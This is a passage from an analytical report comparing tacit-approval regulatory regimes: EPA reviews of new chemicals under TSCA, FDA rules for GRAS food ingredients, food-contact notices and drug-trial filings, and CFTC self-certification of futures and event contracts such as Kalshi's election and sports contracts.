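Between the 2016 amendment and August 2025, about a third of completed notices ended in permission without restrictions. Before the amendment, about 13 per cent of 40,151 notices led to an order, a rule on new uses, or the company withdrawing in the face of action, according to the EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. The EPA therefore intervenes much more often now that it has to decide. But it still barred only 23 chemicals, either outright or pending tests, and a court threw out nine of those orders in 2024.

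The share of new chemicals allowed without restrictions rose from 16 per cent in 2018 to 66 per cent in 2019, and was 14 per cent in 2023. The law was the same throughout, so the swings must come from how officials applied it or from what companies submitted. Requiring a decision makes companies wait for the regulator, but still leaves officials a lot of discretion over how strict to be.

### The queue

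The EPA typically met its 90-day deadline less than 10 per cent of the time between 2017 and 2022, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). The agency can extend a review to 180 days, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* reports that it often gets the applicant's permission to take even longer. Applicants have little to gain by refusing, because they can't sell the chemical until the EPA makes a finding.

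Between fiscal years 2021 and 2023, the EPA received 666 full notices and completed 476. On 1 August 2025, it had 539 open cases, of which 427 were full notices and the rest were applications for exemptions, mainly for chemicals made in small quantities. At that year's pace, completing the 427 notices would take nearly three years. The EPA had 584 open cases in January 2026 and 571 on 1 June, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026).

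The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, reports in *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) that 416 of the 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May had passed the 90-day deadline and that 307 had waited more than a year. Some of the delay is due to the companies. In August 2025, 133 of the 427 open notices were with companies that either owed the EPA information or had yet to sign an order.

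The agency has had more success with exemptions. A company that makes no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for a 30-day review instead of the full one. The EPA (2025) announced that it had completed risk assessments for 106 such applications in two months. Between May and August 2025, open exemption cases fell from 140 to 112, while open full notices rose from 424 to 427. The agency is clearing the easier reviews first, which helps makers of specialist chemicals but leaves the chemicals that companies plan to make in bulk in the queue.

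Douglas Troutman, who now runs the EPA's chemicals office, blames the Biden administration for the backlog, as Kelleher (2026) reports in *EPA Official Touts Controversial TSCA Reforms*. The agency fell behind from 2021 to 2023, but in 2024 it completed more notices than it received. Completions then dropped under the new administration, from 165 cases in fiscal 2024 to 135 in fiscal 2025, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Freedhoff says that four administrations have struggled with the backlog and attributes it mainly to funding.

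### Staff, fees and pressure

Early in the Biden administration, Freedhoff told Congress that the programme had about half the resources it needed. She said in March 2026 that this was still largely true. The part of her old office that administers TSCA had lost about 40 of its roughly 360 people, and eight of the office's 16 division directors had left.

The EPA has staffing and management problems as well as funding problems. GAO found in 2023 that the agency had struggled to recruit and train reviewers and needed better workforce planning. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) called for a systematic way of measuring performance. Companies also get poor guidance. One manufacturer told GAO that it was unsure what to submit because the EPA's guidance dated from June 1997, Manufacturing Dive reported.

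Fees from companies cover about a quarter of the programme's costs. The EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, found in 2023 that the EPA had collected less than it originally projected and had too few staff to finish reviews on time. It also described hotline complaints alleging that staff were pressured to focus on deadlines instead of potential risks. According to Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process* (2023), the American Chemistry Council and a group representing EPA whistleblowers accepted many of the findings but disagreed about who was to blame.

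The complaints are allegations, but they point to a real weakness in the new rule. A chemical can no longer go on sale because nobody got to its file, but a hurried official can still wrongly sign a finding of low risk, much as patent examiners with less time grant more patents. The rule does ensure that a wrong clearance leaves a written finding with reasons that someone can later examine.

### The industry's case and its critics'

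The industry objects to the unpredictability of reviews as much as to their length. David Isaacs of the Semiconductor Industry Association told senators in *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft* (2026) that chip factories use new chemicals in very small amounts, in closed and automated systems where workers have little exposure. Companies decide where to build factories partly based on whether they can count on getting those chemicals.

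Richard Engler, a chemist who spent 17 years at the EPA, testified for a coalition of chemical companies. He blamed the delays on several causes, including poor submissions and the EPA's lack of resources, but he mostly criticized the agency's caution. He estimated that the EPA restricts 85 to 90 per cent of new chemicals, in his view because it treats every hazard as a risk. A shark is a hazard, he said, but not a risk to swimmers if it is nowhere near them, and the EPA in effect requires a shark cage at every beach. His figure is higher than the EPA's table suggests for some years, perhaps partly because the agency's "without restrictions" category can include chemicals that need a new notice before a change of use.

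Delay can also harm health. If a safer replacement waits two years for a finding, customers go on using the old product, which may never have been reviewed. About 62,000 chemicals were already on sale when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and by 2005 the agency had reviewed only an estimated 2 per cent of them. Senator John Curtis gave the example of aircraft that must use an environmentally inferior chemical in the cargo hold although the EPA has cleared a safer one for the passenger cabin. This argument is strong for replacements that really are safer, but a company will naturally describe most of its new products as improvements, and the review is partly meant to check that.

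Other critics think the EPA still lets too much through. At a House hearing in January 2026, the health scientist Tracey Woodruff said that it had approved the overwhelming majority of new chemicals since the amendment. JD Supra's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Legislation to Modernize TSCA* reports that she counted among these approvals the low-volume exemptions for more than 600 PFAS, a family of very long-lasting chemicals. The EPA's figures support her claim on exemptions, since the agency granted 1,966 of the 2,499 applications it completed up to April 2025. The support is weaker for full notices, where outright refusals are rare but more approvals came with restrictions than without.

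Freedhoff argues that a rule like the 2016 one might have prevented some of the country's past contamination, and mentions polluted drinking water, cancer clusters and lead poisoning. This overstates what a rule about new chemicals could have done, because lead and many other notorious pollutants were in use long before 1979. Her argument applies better to chemicals that entered the market between 1979 and 2016, but nobody has good figures on the harm from these.

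### What the before-and-after comparison can show

The clearest finding is that a shortage of reviewers at the EPA now delays new chemicals, whereas before 2016 it let them go on sale unassessed. The agency was short of staff under both rules and had the same 90 days for each review. The missing assessments were hard for the public to see, but an industry group now publishes the backlog on its website. Part of that backlog therefore comes from a check that did not exist before.

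Some of the rest comes from other changes Congress made at the same time. Besides changing what happens when the deadline passes, the amendment required a formal assessment of chemicals that officials used to drop after a quick look. In theory, Congress could have required only a signed, one-page finding for those, which would have ended approval by silence with much less work but been a weaker check. The number of reviewers also did not rise to match the fivefold workload, and the EPA changed its view of how cautious to be several times. The comparison can't separate the effect of the new default from these other changes.

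Companies also responded by filing fewer premanufacture notices. They filed an average of 617 a year from 2010 to 2015 and 181 a year from 2021 to 2024, not counting the separate notices for microorganisms and significant new uses. The number of new chemicals that they reported starting to make fell by almost the same proportion, from 382 a year to 110. Perhaps companies stopped proposing chemicals that they expected the EPA to restrict, a deterrent effect like the one Wollmann found in mergers. Or the delays and new fees may have discouraged them from developing harmless products, or led them to launch elsewhere. The number of notices doesn't show whether the chemicals that companies chose not to develop would have been dangerous or useful.

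The biggest gap is that none of these figures measures harm. Wollmann could count deaths among patients at particular dialysis clinics, but people exposed to an industrial chemical may never learn its name. Outside researchers have trouble too, because companies claimed some information as confidential in about 95 per cent of notices in 2005. The EPA could have a random sample of the chemicals it dropped before 2016 tested, and see how many it would restrict today, to estimate how many the old default wrongly cleared.

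### Whether Congress would restore the old default

Committees in both houses of Congress published draft amendments to TSCA in early 2026. Neither draft plainly restores approval by default. Under the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *A Bill to Amend the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), if the EPA missed a deadline, the company would still have to wait for a decision, but the head of the EPA would personally have to explain the delay in a written statement.

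The House draft would weaken the check in another way. The EPA could restrict a chemical as a possible danger only if harm was "more likely than not". To issue an order because it lacked information, it would have to show either that level of risk or large-scale production and exposure. This requirement is close to the old burden, but with a higher standard of proof. The draft would also make such orders optional, and let the EPA exempt a chemical that another OECD country had approved for the same use, on the presumption that it was safe.

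The Senate draft would sort new chemicals into tiers with different review periods, but leaves the lengths blank. Freedhoff said it was unclear whether a chemical could go on sale if its review period ended before a decision, and warned that allowing this would be a return to the old system. Senator Alex Padilla read the draft as allowing it in several circumstances. In *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026), Bergeson & Campbell, the firm that employs Engler, finds no such route to market except in the proposed "stewardship pathway", under which a company could sell a chemical only for the uses it had described and under an enforceable plan. The two sides could settle this by adding a sentence to the bill stating what happens when a review period ends without a decision.

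Padilla also objected to the Senate draft's "more likely than not" standard. He said the EPA could do nothing about a chemical that it thought had a 45 per cent chance of causing cancer in pregnant women. Engler replied that the agency currently wants about 99 per cent confidence that no harm will occur. Under a standard like the one Padilla described, the EPA could make a finding on every chemical on time and still have to allow a poorly tested one.

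*Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that Congress put off the amendments as the November elections approached. In September, Congress extended the EPA's power to charge fees, but only until 11 December 2026.

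## Food ingredients and drug trials: three rules at one regulator

The FDA must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, but its rules are looser for drug trials, food packaging and some food ingredients. A company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plans, unless the FDA objects. It can sell a new food-packaging material 120 days after notifying the agency, again unless the FDA objects. If it decides that a food ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), it can put the ingredient in food without telling the FDA.

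| | Self-declared food ingredient | Food-contact material | Drug trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Optional | Required | Required |
| Contents | The company's safety case, if it files one | Identity, use and safety data | Trial plan, animal tests, manufacturing details, earlier human use |
| If the FDA does nothing | No effect, since the company could already sell | Sale allowed after 120 days | Trial allowed after 30 days |
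| Later power to act | Declare the ingredient an unapproved additive | End the notice's effect | Stop the trial at any time |

Because the FDA administers all three rules, they differ in fewer of the ways that complicate comparisons between mergers and chemicals. Some differences remain because the FDA's food and drug programmes have separate staff and budgets, and drug companies pay fees that help fund the review of their products.

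### Ingredients that companies clear for themselves

In 1958 Congress required companies to get approval before using a new food additive, but exempted substances, such as vinegar and baking powder, that qualified experts generally recognise as safe for their intended use. The exemption also covers substances that nobody ate in 1958, if scientific evidence supports their safety.

The company decides whether its own ingredient passes the test, though the formal standard is demanding. According to the FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis of a rule the agency proposed in August 2026, the evidence must be as good as the evidence for an approved additive. It must also be public, since experts can't generally agree about data they have never seen.

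Since 1998 companies have been able to notify the FDA when they conclude that an ingredient is generally recognized as safe. The agency gives itself 180 days to reply and can take another 90. The company may sell the ingredient before, during and after that review, so a late reply does it little harm.

By March 2025 the FDA had filed 1,309 notices and closed 1,215 of them. In 961 cases it replied that it had no questions, and in 23 it found the company's case insufficient. In the other 231 the company asked the FDA to stop evaluating, and the agency agreed. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) notes that such a request currently has no regulatory consequences. A company that expects an unfavorable response can therefore ask the FDA to stop and keep selling the ingredient.

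Nobody knows how many ingredients went on sale without a notice. A 2011 study estimated about 1,000, based on interviews with people in the food industry and a review of public notices and reports. The FDA now treats that figure as a lower bound and assumes an upper bound of 3,000. It separately counts 1,740 flavourings that a trade association's expert panel has judged safe and that no FDA regulation authorises.

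If companies had notified the FDA of the 1,000 to 3,000 ingredients, and the FDA had cleared them at the same rate as the others, about 200 to 630 would have ended without a "no questions" letter. This is a rough guide, because companies may withdraw a notice over missing paperwork, and an ingredient with a weak file may still be safe. But companies with weak files also have the most reason not to submit them.

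GAO's *FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients* (2010) found that the FDA reviewed only the decisions companies chose to submit and generally had no information about the rest. The agency had not told companies how to document their decisions, and it did not check whether they had made them properly. It was also slow to reconsider ingredients already in use, and had decided one of the 11 petitions the public filed about them between 2004 and 2008. *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020) concluded that the agency had addressed only a few of GAO's criticisms.

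### Who sits on the expert panels

To establish that an ingredient is "generally recognized" as safe, a company often hires a small panel to say what the scientific community's view is. *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined the 451 safety decisions that companies reported to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made 22 per cent of them, an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer made 13 per cent, and a panel picked by the manufacturer or its consulting firm made 64 per cent. No company used a standing panel appointed by a third party.

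The panels had three or four members on average, and the same people often served on them. One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels, and more than three-quarters of the panels included at least one of the ten busiest experts.

James Heimbach, who has convened such panels for decades, gave the industry's explanation in KQED's *How the Food Industry Relies on Scientists With Big Tobacco Ties*. He said companies go back to the same experts because they have excellent reputations and know the work. This is plausible, since few toxicologists specialise in food ingredients. Neltner and his colleagues counted ties between experts and companies but did not test whether any panel reached the wrong answer. Still, an expert who often finds against clients will presumably get fewer invitations, and a company that dislikes one panel's view can ask another without telling anyone.

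These were also the decisions that companies were willing to show the FDA, and nobody has comparable figures for decisions they made without notifying it. The agency has since published non-binding advice on choosing panel members, but Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini (2023) found in *Out of balance* that the conflicts of interest persisted.

### Tara flour and trans fat

In 2022 Daily Harvest, a meal-delivery company, sold a leek and lentil crumble containing tara flour, a protein-rich powder made from the seeds of a South American tree. About 400 people reported illness, some with liver damage, and some went to hospital. The company recalled the crumble, and its own investigation pointed to the flour.

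The FDA then asked for records showing that the company had judged tara flour to be GRAS. It received none, according to *FDA's New GRAS Rule Cites Tara Flour* (2026) on Marler Blog, published by the law firm representing the people who fell ill. Nobody had sent the agency a notice about the ingredient. The FDA looked into its status only after the outbreak, and found too little data to treat it as safe.

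The case is better evidence of a weakness in the procedure than of harm from the flour. The FDA has found no evidence that tara flour caused the outbreak, Food Engineering reports, though university researchers suggested in 2023 that an unusual amino acid in it could have injured people's livers. Either way, a company put a novel ingredient into ready-made meals and could not show the agency that anyone had assessed it.

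The harm from partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, is much better documented. Food companies had treated these oils as GRAS for decades before the FDA withdrew that status in 2015. The agency had cited an estimate that removing the remaining trans fat from food could prevent up to 7,000 deaths from heart disease a year. The use of these oils in biscuits and margarine was widely known, so a notice would have added nothing. The weakness here was that the agency took years to withdraw GRAS status after the evidence of harm had become strong.

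### The rule proposed in August 2026

On 10 March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, directed the FDA to explore ending the practice of companies clearing ingredients without notice. The agency published a proposed rule on 11 August 2026 and is taking comments until 9 December, so the old system still applies. Gibson Dunn's summary gives the main changes:

- Companies would have to notify the FDA of their GRAS conclusions, with seven exceptions, such as for uses that an existing "no questions" letter already covers.
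- If the FDA stopped evaluating a notice, the company would not have met its duty to notify.
- The agency could update or rescind a "no questions" letter.
- For one year, companies could file a short "streamlined submission" for ingredients already on sale, without the safety evidence.

The FDA expects about 6,740 of these short submissions and estimates that reading them will take about 11 hours each and cost about $23 million in total. It would then post the ingredients on a public list, though it says that a listing does not mean it has reviewed the ingredient's safety. The agency has never had such a list, and it plans to use it to decide which ingredients need a full notice.

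Under the proposal, a company could put an ingredient on the market before sending the notice. If it never sent one, the FDA says it would consider that when choosing which ingredients to examine after sale. Ronholm and Hansen (2026) argue in *A Regulatory Mirage*, written for the advocacy group Consumer Reports, that this leaves disclosure essentially voluntary. They are right about this, the proposal's weakest point, because the threat of an earlier examination does little to a company whose ingredient the FDA has never heard of. As Marler Blog complains, tara flour could have reached customers under the new rule too.

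Ronholm and Hansen also warn that the one-year concession rewards companies for launching ingredients early, and they cite press reports of FDA staff who think the agency has too few people to run the scheme. The proposal would let the agency extend its review by a second 90 days, which suggests that its drafters expect delays.

The FDA is cautious for legal reasons. It used to say it had no power to require notices, according to Morrison Foerster's *Proposed Food Additive Reporting Would Upend Decades of Voluntary Disclosure* (2026), and one of the firm's lawyers predicts that parts of the rule may not survive in their current form. The agency says that requiring notice is different from requiring approval, which would be harder to argue if companies had to wait for its answer. Consumer Reports disagrees and thinks existing law would allow review before sale. Congress could settle the question,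 but Gibson Dunn reported in August that no pending bill had bipartisan support.

### The packaging notice that companies prefer

Food-contact materials, such as the coating inside a can, the plastic of a yoghurt pot and the glue in a paper bag, can pass into food in small amounts. Under a procedure that Congress created in 1997, the manufacturer sends the FDA a notice identifying the substance and its use, with the data behind its conclusion that the use is safe. If the FDA does not object within 120 days of receiving a complete notice, the notice takes effect and the manufacturer may sell the substance for that use.

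This works like the EPA's old rule for new chemicals, except that the company has to supply test results. The more of a substance people are likely to eat, the more toxicity data the FDA expects, and it can refuse to start the review period without that data.

Companies could in theory avoid the food-contact procedure by declaring a packaging substance GRAS. According to the FDA's economic analysis, they rarely send it GRAS notices for these substances because they generally prefer the food-contact procedure. They prefer it because a food-contact notice covers only the manufacturer named in it, so a competitor selling the same substance has to file its own, whereas a GRAS conclusion gives no protection from competition. Some companies may still declare packaging substances safe without telling anyone, but the preference suggests that firms will file a notice and wait if they get something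 valuable in return.

Congress also anticipated that files might go unread for lack of reviewers. Under the 1997 law, the programme does not operate in a year when it lacks adequate funding, and companies would then have to go back to asking for approval.

The FDA later regretted letting some substances through this procedure. Some grease-resistant coatings for pizza boxes and fast-food wrappers contained PFAS, long-lasting chemicals that also concern the EPA. In 2020 FDA scientists reported evidence from rodents that a compound linked to some of these coatings stayed in the body longer than they had thought. Manufacturers agreed to phase the products out, and in January 2025 the agency declared 35 of the old notices no longer effective. People had been exposed for years, so by today's evidence these clearances were wrong. But the FDA could tell from its own files which companies to contact,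 and it would have had no such record of an ingredient that a company had cleared in private.

### Thirty days before a drug trial

A company that wants to give an unapproved drug to people must first file an investigational new drug application, or IND. University researchers must do so too. The filing is large. It includes:

- the plan for the trial, with the doses, the number of participants and the checks on their health
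- the results of tests in animals, including signs of poisoning
- how the sponsor makes the drug and keeps its quality constant
- anything already known from giving it to people
- the qualifications of the doctors running the trial.

The trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the filing, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". During that time, a team that normally includes a physician, a toxicologist and a chemist reads the filing. If the toxicologist thinks the animal studies are too short to support a month of daily doses, she can recommend a hold or ask the company to shorten the trial.

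The grounds for a hold favour the FDA, which can stop a first trial if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the filing lacks enough information to assess the risk. Before 2016 the EPA could not act on missing information alone. The company must answer the FDA's objections before it can start the trial. The agency then has 30 days to respond, and the trial stays on hold until the agency lifts it. The FDA can also impose a hold years later if participants fall ill.

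Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser, both then at the FDA, studied one year of these filings in *Investigational New Drug Applications* (2016). The FDA put on hold about 9 per cent of the roughly 1,400 new applications to its drug centre. Reviewers' main reasons concerned toxicology, the quality of the manufactured drug, and the clinical plan. A typical problem with the clinical plan is a starting dose that the animal data do not support.

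The 9 per cent figure probably understates how much the reviewers changed, because sponsors can meet the FDA before they file, and many fix problems during the 30-day review after a reviewer telephones about them. The figure also does not show how many of the held trials would have been harmless, or how many of the others went on to hurt people.

In 1993, fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, killed five of the 15 participants in a trial by causing liver failure that appeared only after weeks of treatment. Animal tests had not predicted this, so a reviewer with a year to read the file might well have cleared the trial too.

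### Why the trial rule works better

Unlike GRAS, the trial rule has some evidence behind it. The FDA knows how many trials companies proposed, how many it stopped and why, but it does not know the total number of GRAS ingredients to within a factor of three. This makes a direct comparison of harm impossible. It would be odd anyway to call drug trials "safer" than new ingredients, because the drugs are more dangerous to begin with.

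Still, the trial rule catches problems that the GRAS rule misses, for fairly clear reasons. Every sponsor must file evidence that a reviewer can check, and the reviewer can put the trial on hold if there is too little of it. The hold rate shows that reviewers use this power often enough for sponsors to expect it. Under the GRAS rule, a company that doubts its evidence can choose not to notify the FDA, or can withdraw its notice.

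The default is also less dangerous in a trial. A wrong clearance exposes a limited number of consenting volunteers, with doctors watching them and a separate ethics committee overseeing the study. Whoever runs the trial must report serious unexpected reactions to the FDA. A wrong clearance of a food ingredient may expose millions of people who don't know they are eating it, and if some of them develop liver trouble, their doctors are unlikely to ask about the ingredient. Part of the trial rule's success may therefore come from these conditions, which a regulator can't reproduce by adopting the 30-day deadline alone.

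Fees from drug companies help pay for the scientists who read trial filings, but companies pay no fee for a GRAS notice.

The trial rule is also weak where researchers classify their own studies. Some studies, mostly of drugs already on sale, do not need an IND, and researchers usually judge for themselves whether theirs is exempt. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The researchers had not filed an IND, and the FDA later concluded that they should have. Critics found decades-old reports of lung damage from the drug that the researchers had missed. Without an IND, the FDA's toxicologists had no chance to look for those reports, though they might have missed them too.

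### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best evidence on how deadlines affect reviewers comes from a later stage than the 30-day limit, when a company applies to sell a drug. Under a 1992 law, companies pay the FDA fees and the agency commits to deciding most applications within a set time. That time was at first twelve months for an ordinary drug and later ten, with six for an urgent one. If the FDA misses the date, the drug stays off the market, so any effect of the deadline comes from pressure on staff and managers, who know that Congress and the industry watch whether the agency meets its deadlines.

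Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested for such an effect in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that after the law passed, approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and 3.3 times the odds of having a dosage form discontinued by the manufacturer.

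These estimates are imprecise because companies withdraw few drugs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the effect could be small or very large.

FDA officials replied in a letter to the journal that the study's data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the link. This objection was serious because the comparison depends on which side of a cutoff each approval falls, and with so few withdrawals, reclassifying two or three drugs can change the result a great deal. Carpenter and his co-authors reanalysed the data and stood by their main finding.

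In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other co-authors again found that approvals piled up before deadlines. The drugs approved then again had higher rates of safety problems, this time measured by withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's outside advisory committees suggested that one way deadlines might cause these problems is by cutting short the discussion late in a review, when officials settle the remaining doubts and decide what to tell doctors.

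The main alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review. A drug with an awkward side effect would still be in dispute at the deadline, and it would also be more likely to cause trouble later, however long officials had. The comparison group, which includes drugs approved after their deadlines, provides partial evidence against this. If difficulty were the whole explanation, those drugs should have done at least as badly. But officials may have let the deadline pass when they saw a problem and wanted it solved, which would make the late approvals safer for a different reason. No one assigned deadlines at random, so the studies can't fully separate these explanations.

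A hurried drug reviewer can also meet the deadline by sending a letter that refuses approval and lists what is missing, just as a trial reviewer can by imposing a hold. That makes the findings more worrying for tacit approval, where only refusing requires work before the deadline. Nobody has published a similar test of the 30-day trial rule, and one would be hard to run because most sponsors get their answer at about the same point whether or not the reviewer finished early.

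## Futures and event contracts certified by the exchanges that list them

An American futures exchange can start trading a new contract one business day after notifying the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees trading in futures and similar products. By comparison, a company planning a drug trial must give the FDA 30 days' notice. A futures contract fixes a price now for something the parties will deliver or settle later, so a farmer can use one in spring to lock in a price for the autumn harvest.

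Until 2000, exchanges needed the CFTC's approval for every new contract and had to show that it was not contrary to the public interest. The CFTC took this to mean, among other things, that the contract needed an economic purpose, such as helping businesses protect themselves against price changes. Congress then let exchanges certify for themselves that a contract complies with the law. Exchanges can still ask for approval, but according to the CFTC (2024) they typically certify instead.

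### Trading by the next morning

An exchange's notice contains its certification and a concise explanation of the contract's terms, what the contract is based on and why it complies. If the notice arrives before 8:15 a.m. on a Tuesday, trading can start at 8:15 a.m. on Wednesday (CFTC, *Provisions Common to Registered Entities*, 2024).

Officials can seldom study a new product in a day, and their silence is not approval. They can keep reviewing it after trading starts, but they have few ways to stop trading. According to the CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the agency can suspend, or "stay", a listing only while it pursues a case that the certification was false or a petition to change the contract's terms. It can also bring an enforcement case against an exchange that breaks its legal duties, such as the duty to list only contracts that traders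 cannot easily manipulate.

An exchange that changes its rules has to wait longer than one that launches a product. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Provisions Common to Registered Entities*, a rule change takes effect ten business days after the exchange certifies it. The CFTC can stay the change for 90 days if it raises novel or complex issues, if the exchange has explained it badly, or if it may conflict with the law. The agency must then invite public comments. If it has not objected by the end of the 90 days, the change takes effect.

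When an exchange asks the CFTC to approve a new contract, the contract is tacitly approved if the agency does not reply within 45 days. The agency can extend this period for novel or complex contracts. The 45-day period restarts if the exchange makes a substantive change that the CFTC did not request, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation. An exchange might accept weeks of lost trading because approval gives it more protection from a later objection.

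Event contracts pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Since 2010 the CFTC has also had the power to prohibit those that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. It has 90 days from the start of a review to decide.

| Route | Wait before starting | If the CFTC does nothing | Grounds for stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
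| Certify a new contract | One business day | Trading starts | A false certification, or a petition to change the terms |
| Certify a rule change | Ten business days | The change takes effect | Conflict with the law |
| Ask for approval of a contract | 45 days | Tacit approval | Conflict with the law |
| Review of an event contract | None, unless the exchange agrees to hold off | Unclear under the 2011 rule | Listed activity, and contrary to the public interest |

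### Why ordinary contracts cause little trouble

The main argument for certification is that the old approval process was slow and stopped very little. The CFTC reports that it never prohibited a contract for lacking an economic purpose. In 1982 a representative of the Minneapolis Grain Exchange told Congress that the approval process was "very costly and time consuming". Still, exchanges may have held back weak contracts because they expected a refusal, as clinic chains seem to have done with mergers in Wollmann's study of the dialysis industry.

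A committee advising the CFTC argued in 1976 that an unsuccessful contract does little harm because people do not trade it. The argument is persuasive for a new wheat or interest-rate contract, whose buyers are mostly professionals. The exchange also has a legal duty to watch for manipulation, and it earns fees only if traders trust its prices. Such contracts have drawn little controversy since 2000, though a count of failures would be stronger evidence. The argument is less persuasive when a contract can succeed commercially and still harm its users or people outside the market.

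### Bitcoin futures in December 2017

On 1 December 2017 two Chicago exchanges, CME and the CBOE Futures Exchange, certified bitcoin futures, and the Cantor Exchange certified a bitcoin option. In a CFTC (2017) statement that day, the agency's chairman, Christopher Giancarlo, called bitcoin a commodity "unlike any the Commission has dealt with in the past". The agency stressed that it had not approved the products and had only limited grounds for staying a certification.

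According to a CFTC (2018) background paper, the staff instead carried out what the agency called "heightened review". They talked to the exchanges before the filings, and the exchanges accepted conditions. CME required traders to put down deposits of 47 per cent of a bitcoin contract's value, and CBOE required 44 per cent. The exchanges also agreed to report traders with positions as small as five bitcoins and to obtain data from the platforms where people trade bitcoin itself.

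These conditions were useful, but the CFTC got them by persuasion. A large exchange has good reason to cooperate with an agency that supervises the rest of its business, while a start-up with one product may have less reason to.

Some market participants complained that the CFTC had held no public hearings. Firms that clear futures trades had a particular interest, because they may have to share the losses if a price jumps and traders can't pay, while the exchange that certified the contract collects the fees. Giancarlo replied that "there is no avenue for public input" into the staff's review of certifications, according to *CFTC MRAC Meeting* (2018), a summary of an advisory committee meeting by the securities trade association SIFMA. He asked his staff to consider making exchanges disclose how they had consulted others.

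The agency may have had more power than it suggested. It could have stayed the listings while it argued that the certifications were false because bitcoin's price was easy to manipulate. It did not try, and it might well have lost if it had. Bitcoin lost more than 80 per cent of its value within a year of its December 2017 peak, but no clearing house failed, perhaps partly because of the high deposits.

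### The order against Kalshi's election contracts

The CFTC's 2011 rule on event contracts banned contracts on certain listed activities without defining those activities or clearly requiring a finding about the public interest. The law firm Cahill says that, as a result, nearly every effort to apply the rule has led to a dispute.

The CFTC counts three 90-day reviews since then. In 2012 it prohibited the exchange Nadex from listing election contracts. In December 2020 it began reviewing ErisX's contracts on American football games, and the exchange withdrew them one day before the deadline. A commissioner later said that staff had already drafted an order prohibiting them.

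The third review concerned Kalshi, an exchange that specialises in event contracts. In June 2023, Kalshi certified contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. The CFTC opened a review, asked Kalshi to suspend the listing, and prohibited the contracts in September. It reasoned that gaming includes staking money on a contest between other people, that many states ban betting on elections, and that the contracts could damage the integrity of elections or public confidence in them.

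Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 a federal judge, Jia Cobb, set the order aside. She held that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity, so she did not decide whether they were against the public interest. An appeals court refused to suspend her ruling, and the contracts were trading on Kalshi about a month before the November election. The CFTC later asked to drop its appeal, and the court dismissed it in May 2025.

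The review worked as Congress intended until the court case. Officials noticed a doubtful contract, asked for a pause and gave a reasoned decision on time. They lost because a judge read two words in the law, "involve" and "gaming", more narrowly than they did.

### Sports contracts and the growth since 2025

In December 2024 Nadex, by then owned by the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com, certified contracts on sports events, including the Super Bowl. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the CFTC announced a 90-day review and asked Nadex to stop trading the contracts. Nadex kept trading them, and the CFTC issued no order. The agency's count of three reviews does not include this one. Kalshi certified its own sports contracts in January 2025.

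Exchanges historically listed about five event contracts a year. They listed more than 220 in 2021, and over 8,000 were trading in May 2026. At one of the largest prediction markets (exchanges for event contracts), the average number listed each day rose from about 1,600 in April 2025 to 162,000 in April 2026. These daily figures probably count each variation separately, such as every possible score in a game.

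KPMG (2026) notes that exchanges can certify some closely related event contracts as a class. The CFTC may therefore receive far fewer notices than there are contracts, which saves paperwork for both sides, but a class-wide notice may give officials little detail about any one contract. In its June 2026 proposal, the CFTC warned exchanges that a general description would not be enough for contracts that may involve a listed activity.

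According to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, the final version of that rule reports about $6 billion of trading in sports contracts in December 2025, across 1.55 million customer accounts. State gambling regulators object that exchanges are offering sports betting without holding a state licence or paying the taxes that licensed bookmakers pay. Several have ordered exchanges to stop, and the exchanges have gone to court, arguing that only the CFTC may regulate them. In 2026 a federal appeals court agreed, in a case between Kalshi and New Jersey, that federal law gives the CFTC exclusive authority over event contracts.

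The prohibition in the 2010 law covers contracts that involve activity unlawful "under any Federal or State law", but a state's view has no effect under that provision unless the CFTC decides to act on it.

### What it takes to stop a product that is already trading

Before 2000 an exchange had to persuade the CFTC that its contract was acceptable. Now the contract is lawful to trade unless the agency proves otherwise. By the time the agency tries, customers hold positions and the exchange is earning fees it can spend on lawyers, so the agency faces opposition that did not exist when the exchange filed its notice. In its June 2026 proposal, the CFTC counted these customers' "reliance interests" among the reasons to be careful about prohibiting a contract.

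The proposal shows how much work such a case could take. The CFTC would have to begin a review within ten days of the listing, with a written finding that the contract involves a listed activity and may be contrary to the public interest. The steps would then be:

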